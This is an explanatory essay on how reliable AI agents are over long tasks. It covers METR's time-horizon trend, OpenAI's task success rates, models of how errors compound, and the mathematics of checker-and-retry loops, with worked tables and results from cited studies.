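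The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

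But a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' 80% horizons were still within the 2-to-30-minute range at the end of 2025, so some of their earlier growth may exaggerate how much the agents had improved. The rise to three hours is more impressive because it happened outside that range.

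METR's latest results, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include some tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. (METR's other recent study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about the speed of research rather than reliability.)

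### Other kinds of work

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated 50% horizons from nine existing tests and from records of Tesla's driving software. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models in early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs as a person does were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. On one of these tests, OSWorld, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved clicking in the wrong place, which suggests that one unreliable skill can make an agent fail a task it has planned correctly.

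Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR took the average distance Tesla's cars drove before a person had to take over, converted it into driving time, and found that it doubled only about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, cutting the number of failures per hour by a factor of ten takes about five and a half years. With a doubling time of four months, it would take a little over a year. The driving data come from volunteers, who may use the software only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Still, this is the only case in the study that measures real use rather than a test, and it shows the slowest progress.

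Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, because finding the answer in a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps. For tasks like this, a time horizon is a poor measure of what an agent can do.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing real work. In September 2026 it released a chart of how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths, month by month from January to July, and in November it extended the series to October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these success rates:

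| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the charts to argue that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. He reads an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes from the first chart, with little change through July. He gets 16 minutes from the November data, after raising the figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes from a similar chart from Google. Using the same models' scores on a general index of AI capability, he estimates that METR's test would show 80% horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

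A rough calculation from the table supports his figure for OpenAI. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoint of each range) and draw METR's curve through the success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain, especially at 80%, because the data begin at two hours and the curve has to be extended to much shorter tasks. But they show how an agent can improve a lot on long tasks while its 80% horizon hardly changes.

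One reason may be that agents' success at OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If an agent keeps failing at one kind of work even when the task is short, its overall success rate reaches 80% only for very short tasks. The 80% horizon is then a poor guide to the work the agent does well.

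Naam's comparison with METR also mixes two ways of measuring human time. METR times people who are new to the material, and they can take 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers. That could explain much of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, which is Naam's explanation, or from errors in his estimate, since he infers the METR figures from another index.

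The slow growth is harder to interpret because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but they are tidier than real work.

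### How both findings can be true

METR and the Princeton group measure improvement differently. If an agent's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, each rise lengthens its time horizon, but its consistency score on that task falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64. An agent that is learning harder tasks will always complete some of them only part of the time, so its consistency can stay flat while its horizon grows quickly.

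Unlike METR's 80% horizon, the Princeton scores can also distinguish an agent that always completes the same 80% of its tasks from one that has an 80% chance of completing each task.

A longer horizon does not necessarily mean that users see fewer failures, because they may also give the agent longer tasks. If an agent's 50% horizon grows from two hours to eight, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 67% to 89% under the simple curve $h/(h+t)$, where $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the task length. A user who still gives it one-hour tasks therefore sees two-thirds fewer failures. But a user who moves from two-hour tasks to eight-hour ones sees half of them fail, just as before.

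The two groups largely agree on which kind of work improves most. The Princeton scores rose more on τ-bench, which has fixed tools and rules, than on the open web, and the agents METR tested do better at tasks a program can check than at tasks that need judgment. Neither group has shown that agents reach the reliability that high-stakes work needs. A success rate of 80% is below one nine (90%), and METR expects, but has not shown, that horizons at 99% or above will grow just as fast.

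## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent has more chances to fail on a long task than on a short one. How quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on how often it fails at a single step, whether it can recover from a mistake, and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Success over many steps

In the simplest model, an agent has the same success rate $p$ at every step, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing an $n$-step task is then $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never.

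To find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to some level $s$, we set $p^n=s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, this 50% horizon is about 693 steps. When errors are rare, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

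The formula also shows how reliable each step must be for the whole task to be reliable. When errors are rare, a task of $n$ steps fails about $n$ times as often as a single step. An agent that must complete 99% of its 100-step tasks therefore needs to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula on a slide at a 2023 debate at New York University to argue that language models have a basic defect. In a later version of the slide, LeCun (2024) applied it to single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. He called such models "doomed" and thought only a major redesign would fix them. He was still saying so in September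 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The same formula can also be a reason for optimism because, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, small gains in accuracy matter more as accuracy approaches 100%. Going from 89% to 90% per step adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 34 steps to 69. An agent needs 98.9% accuracy for a horizon of 64 steps, 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be slowing, even though the agent could do tasks twice as long each time.

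These two readings are compatible. LeCun is right that, for any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. But real tasks end, so an agent only needs an error rate low enough for the tasks people give it. An answer of 10,000 tokens has a 50% chance of being correct if the error rate is about 0.007% per token, and the formula doesn't rule out reaching that rate through training.

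### What the formula leaves out

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a system never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself as it went.

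*Beyond Exponential Decay*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar objection. It argues that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent, which is unlikely when a model rereads its own output before writing each new token. Dependence can help or hurt, because a model that reads its earlier mistake may correct it or build on it.

The ability to recover from errors makes the biggest difference. Miranda suggests an alternative model in which a system is either on track or off track and can move between the two. Suppose it goes off track at 1% of steps and, once off track, gets back at 10% of steps. In any long run, it will be on track about 91% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits real systems that work with a checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but has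 not reported any results.

Recovery only helps if the mistake hasn't already done lasting damage. A system that makes a mistake in a proof can go back and try another approach, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier can't undo the payment by noticing the mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. Minutes here are measured by how long the task would take a human. The agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and this is its 50% time horizon.

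An agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work by doing the same thing twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon:

- The 80% horizon is about 1/3 as long.
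- The 90% horizon is about 1/7 as long.
- The 99% horizon is about 1/70 as long.
- The 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 as long. (Ord's text has 1/70 here too, but his formula gives 1/700.)

Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found at the time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine takes about two more years. If they double every four months, the 99% horizon lags by about two years, and each further nine adds about 13 months.

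Ord's curve fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own S-shaped curve did, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 3.9. The fit looks worse for some later models. METR's figures give a ratio of 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10.7 for Claude Opus 4.5.

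People didn't fit the model either. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combine people of different abilities, and this could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

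### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

$$\text{chance of success} = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ is the shape. If $k$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and this is Ord's model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. If $k$ is 0.6, the hazard rate four hours into a task is 43% lower than after one hour.

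Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The value for humans was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord says these results convinced him that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. If so, they succeed more often than his earlier constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

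The difference is huge at high success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes under a constant hazard rate, but only about 16 seconds under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Here are the results for five curves, all with the same 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1 h 37 min | 4 min 21 s | 6% |
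| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 1 h 25 min | 2 min 43 s | 9% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 45 min | 16 s | 20% |
| METR's curve, slope 1.11 | 1 h 26 min | 4 min 47 s | 18% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.81 | 54 min | 1 min 2 s | 25% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two, and the 99% horizons by a factor of 18. At 99.9%, the longest and shortest horizons in this set would differ by a factor of 108.

Both slopes for METR's curve are estimates for GPT-5. The higher one comes from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), and the lower one is implied by METR's published horizons. With the lower slope, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon only four times as long as the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 does. So even researchers who agree on the type of curve can get very different 99% horizons.

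The data don't show which curve is right. METR's curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible to begin with. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A strange result for Claude Opus 4.5 adds to his doubts. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary, so he expected it to have a lower shape parameter, as humans do, but Hamilton's estimate was about the same as for the other models.

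To choose between the curves, researchers would have to test agents on tasks that take people a few seconds. On a 16-second task, the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts a 1% failure rate, while METR's curve with the higher slope predicts 0.04%. A few hundred runs could distinguish these rates if every task were sound, but one faulty task in a hundred would make even a perfect agent appear to fail 1% of the time. METR runs each task six times, but this doesn't remove the error because a faulty task has the same fault on every run.

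Tasks lasting seconds may also test different skills from tasks lasting hours. For a person with a 50% horizon of five hours and a shape of 0.37, the extrapolation gives a 99% horizon of about a fifth of a second, which isn't long enough to read the instructions. A firm that needs 99% reliability therefore can't use a published 50% horizon to decide which tasks it can safely hand over. It has to measure the agent's success rate on those tasks.

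### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

Hamilton's curves, which seem to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, can appear even when no agent improves in this way, because some tasks are harder for AI than others that take people just as long.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian report the same pattern across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

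When a group contains both reliable and unreliable items, its failure rate can fall over time even if no item improves. Suppose half the light bulbs in a building come from a bad factory and burn out quickly. The failure rate will be high at first and then fall, because most of the bad bulbs have gone. An observer could mistake this for bulbs becoming more durable with age.

Tasks can do the same. Imagine that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour:

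| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Prediction if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

The hazard rate is constant within each task, but the average success rate across tasks falls more and more slowly, as it would if the hazard rate were dropping. At eight hours, nearly all the successes are on the easy tasks.

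Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao has since proved a stronger result. Any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or even rising ones. The same is true of METR's curve when its slope is 1 or less. Success rates for tasks of different lengths therefore can't show that the hazard rate falls within a task, however many tasks researchers use.

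Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In the table, the chance of two successes at a one-hour task is 58%, the same as the average success rate for two-hour tasks. If the hazard rate fell during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be safer than the first, so two successes at a one-hour task would be less likely than one at a two-hour task, and if it rose, they would be more likely.

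Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls for any model. It seemed to rise for the five best models in an older set of results. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising rate. In it, the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter.

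The evidence for a rising hazard rate is weak, though. In METR's newer data, the rise disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Runs that fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server, could also make the hazard rate seem to rise. Even if the calculation is right, it may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does. Zhao is the preprint's only author and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The preprint's negative conclusion, that METR's curves don't show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on, is better supported.

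### How one error leads to another

A good way to study how errors accumulate during a task is to have a model repeat the same kind of step many times and see when it fails. Sinha and colleagues designed a task for this that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

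All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

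The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on. This was not just because they carried a wrong total forward, since a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

A model might do worse as a conversation goes on because of the length itself or because the conversation contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The small models did worse than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length mattered. But the models also did worse as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

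Larger models coped better with the length of the task, but not with errors in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but became less accurate the more mistakes it contained. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong answers probably continues with another one.

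This problem didn't appear in thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering and have been trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct results. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

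Thinking also let models do many more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and found the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. The results for thinking models were much better:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Per-step success rate, if constant |
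|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

We calculated the last column ourselves from $p^n$. GPT-5 completes 18 times as many steps as Gemini, although its per-step success rate is less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

These models date from 2025, and the researchers tested each of the leading ones on only 20 to 50 lists. The task is also artificial, since a spreadsheet or an agent that can run code could add up the numbers without errors. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have the correct method for a task and fail because it has to repeat a simple step too many times.

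Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent tests and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because it is often debatable which step in a real task was wrong.

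### Rechecking and forgetting

If earlier mistakes cause later ones, checking for them might help. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, redo the whole sum. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checking filled up the limited amount of text they could handle, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

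When the researchers hid a model's earlier mistakes by showing it only its most recent turns, its accuracy improved, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total from its history, but an agent debugging a program may need something it found fifty steps earlier.

By contrast, Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that with a shortened history, success fell faster as tasks got longer, even though the models still received a summary of the task's current state. He analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on several kinds of simple task, including tracking account balances and making a series of edits to a short text. Mittal thinks the models lost earlier reasoning they had been relying on. Cutting an agent's history can therefore remove its mistakes or remove what it needs, depending on the task.

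Mittal's results also show that $p^n$ can fit well even when its assumptions are wrong. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, $p^n$ described the fall in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so $p$ was not constant.

On his most realistic task, success fell much faster than $p^n$ predicts. An agent had to follow a chain of links, and could see each link only after inspecting the one before it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, and 87% of the time with eight. At the error rate implied by the eight-link result, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. A test that stopped at four links would have missed this drop entirely. The models in this study are small or old by current standards,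 so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how today's best agents would perform.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similarly sudden collapse in accuracy when models repeated a simple operation, typically after 10 to 300 repetitions. The models can handle about 100,000 tokens of text, so they had not reached their length limit. The paper's explanation is that each new output depends on all the earlier ones, so small errors can spread and reinforce one another. As the task gets longer, the number of pairs of outputs that can affect each other grows with the square of the number of outputs.

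### Runs that go well and runs that derail

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It found no general theory that predicts how agents fail as tasks get longer. The evidence it reviews often shows runs that either go well or go badly wrong, rather than a smooth decline.

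In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. The more capable models make a profit in most runs. But every model sometimes falls into what one survey calls a "meltdown" loop, and it rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear connection with how full the model's working memory is, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what causes them.

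The average error rate alone doesn't show how many long tasks will succeed, because errors may cluster in a few bad runs. Suppose an agent averages five errors per 1,000-step task, or 0.5% per step. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of its runs will be free of errors. But if it makes 50 errors in one run out of ten and none in the others, 90% of its runs will be free of errors.

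## What a checking loop does to the error rate

A checking loop can make an unreliable agent much more reliable, because it stops some errors before they ruin the rest of the task. How much it helps depends on how many errors the checker catches, how often it rejects good work, and what the agent does after a rejection.

### Trying again until an output passes

In the simplest loop, the agent throws away a rejected output and redoes the step from scratch. Suppose the agent gets a step right 95% of the time, and the checker has a detection rate $d$ of 80% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 5%. In 10,000 attempts, the agent produces 9,500 right outputs and 500 wrong ones. The checker accepts 9,025 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones, so the odds that an accepted output is right are about 90 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 without the checker. The agent then redoes the 875 rejected steps, and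 the new outputs that pass are right in the same proportion.

In general, if $p$ is the success rate before checking and $p'$ is the success rate among accepted outputs, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

These are the results for an agent with a 95% success rate and a checker with a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Detection rate | Odds that an accepted step is right | Per-step success rate | Success over 100 steps |
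|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 19 to 1 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 33% |
| 90% | 181 to 1 | 99.4% | 58% |
| 99% | 1,805 to 1 | 99.94% | 95% |

If the checker catches 99% of errors, about one error gets through in every 1,800 steps. To match that without a checker, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.055%, a roughly 90-fold reduction.

In this kind of loop, missed errors hurt accuracy far more than false alarms do. If the checker with 99% detection rejected half of all correct outputs instead of 5%, accuracy would fall only as much as if its detection rate dropped to 98.1%. The false alarms would mainly add work, since the agent would need about 2.1 attempts per step instead of 1.1. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) suggests that needless retries also give a model new chances to make mistakes, though here any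 new mistake would still have to get past the checker.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how often automatic checkers go wrong, describes two checkers that differ in how much they raise the odds that an accepted answer is right. On a set of maths problems, a general language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which multiplies those odds by only 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to grade maths, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 30. The comparison may overstate AceMath's advantage, because researchers created the wrong answers in its test by artificial corruption, and such errors could be easier to spot than real ones.

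The formula also predicts real results fairly well. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as both solvers and checkers, in all 144 pairings. Each solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer, up to a limit of ten attempts. The predicted gains matched the actual gains much better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes no limit on attempts.

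### Steps that keep failing

In the formula, every new attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent gets 95% of steps right every time it tries them and the other 5% wrong every time. It will retry those failing steps until the checker accepts a wrong output, so the final error rate is still 5%, whether the checker catches 80% of errors or 99%.

A less extreme mixture causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 80% of steps are easy, with a 95% success rate, and 20% are hard, with a 2% success rate. The checker catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. The outputs it accepts on the first attempt are right 94% of the time, but those it accepts on the fourth are right only 11% of the time, because nearly all the steps still in the loop by then are hard.

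Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry short programming problems until a program passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether the program was correct. Programs that passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, because too many of the programs that passed were faulty.

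They also calculated the best number of attempts if a correct program earned a reward, a faulty one incurred a penalty and giving up brought neither. It was often below ten, even when computing was free. If the penalty was larger than the reward, it could be zero for a weak model. The models are from 2024, but any agent that finds some problems much harder than others faces the same trade-off.

A good loop therefore limits the number of attempts and passes the step to a person when they run out. If a step is impossible and the limit is ten attempts, a checker that catches 99% of wrong outputs rejects all ten 90% of the time, so the step usually reaches a person. A checker that catches 80% rejects all ten only 11% of the time.

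### Repairing a rejected output

An agent can also revise a rejected output instead of starting again. Revision keeps the good parts of the work, but it can spoil an answer that was right to begin with. Let $r$ be the repair rate, the share of detected errors that the agent fixes, and let $h$ be the share of false alarms that end with the agent spoiling a correct answer. One round of checking and repair turns a share $(1-p)\,d\,r$ of all outputs from wrong to right, and a share $p\,f\,h$ from right to wrong. It improves accuracy only if

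$$(1-p)\,d\,r > p\,f\,h$$

The same checker can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose it catches 60% of errors and the model fixes half of those it catches. The checker also rejects 10% of right answers, and the model spoils half of those. For 2,000 answers, the results are:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before checking | 1,200 (60%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 240 of 800 | 30 of 100 |
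| Right answers spoiled | 60 of 1,200 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Right after checking | 1,380 (69%) | 1,835 (92%) |

A strong model has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil, so checking can lower its accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition for a net gain as a ratio. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times, so a model that spoils more than about 5.3% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every error. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

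An experiment in chemistry shows how much the benefit depends on the model. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a program that compared the chemical formulas in a model's answer with a database. When it found an error, it gave the model the correct formula and asked for a revision. These are the error rates among the formulas that each model gave:

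| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |

The improvements for the last two models were too small to be statistically significant. On physical constants, which the strongest models already knew well, checking made their answers slightly worse.

Across all four models, the program caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models fixed 97% of the ones it caught. With those rates, the repair arithmetic predicts that an error rate of 22% will fall to 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because Polat and colleagues measured the rates in the same runs. The close match does suggest that spoiled answers hardly mattered here, since the prediction leaves them out.

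Catching more errors didn't always improve accuracy. For formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms), the database check caught only 19% of errors. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged disagreement among a model's repeated answers. Detection rose to about 94%, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. For Claude Sonnet 5, the new check also rejected 94% of the correct answers, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. The check also didn't give the models a correct value to use, and only 46% of the revised answers were right.

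The rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones can change a great deal when one model replaces another. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2, which solved 84% of them alone. After reading worked solutions by a weaker model, Mistral, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Llama also corrected a smaller share of its errors and spoiled a larger share of its right answers than Mistral did, so the difference in starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the results.

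The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix, so a larger share of their errors comes from misunderstanding the problem. If so, a loop that worked for one model may need retesting on its replacement, even if the checker hasn't changed.

Repeating the repair doesn't solve the problem. In the example with the weak and strong models, each round fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. These effects balance when accuracy reaches $0.30/(0.30+0.05)$, or about 86%. More rounds therefore raise the weak model's accuracy towards 86% and lower the strong model's towards the same level.

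In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction by choosing a model's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Repeated revision brought the small model Llama3-8B to the same final accuracy every time. Their formula assumes that the correcting and spoiling rates stay constant across rounds, which was roughly true for that model. But *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revisions after the first added almost nothing in any of its tests, so extra rounds may not be worth running.

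### Errors that escape every check

If one check misses too many errors, one remedy is to add more. If an output must pass several independent checks that each catch 80% of errors, one error in five gets past the first check, one in 25 gets past two and one in 125 gets past three. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses this reasoning to justify having a model check each answer three times.

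But if a model misreads an instruction, it may make the same mistake in all three checks, and a different model may make it too. Lu and colleagues found that checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the solver's answers tended to resemble their own.

Suppose that 10% of the agent's errors fall in such a blind spot and escape every check, while each check independently catches 80% of the others. For an agent with a 95% success rate and checks that raise no false alarms, success over 100 steps is:

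| Number of checks | No blind spot | 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 96% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 59% |

Further checks make almost no difference. Even if they caught every error outside the blind spot, 5 wrong outputs would still pass for every 950 right ones. That limits the success rate to about 99.5% per step, or about 59% over 100 steps.

A better model that gets 99% of steps right before checking, with the same 10% blind spot, can complete up to 90% of 100-step tasks. The other way to raise the completion rate is to shrink the blind spot. For the agent that gets 95% of steps right to complete 99% of 100-step tasks, its checks together must miss no more than about one error in 500. More checks of the same kind won't achieve that, so at least one check has to work differently, such as running a program instead of asking a model whether the program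 looks right.

### Where to put the checks

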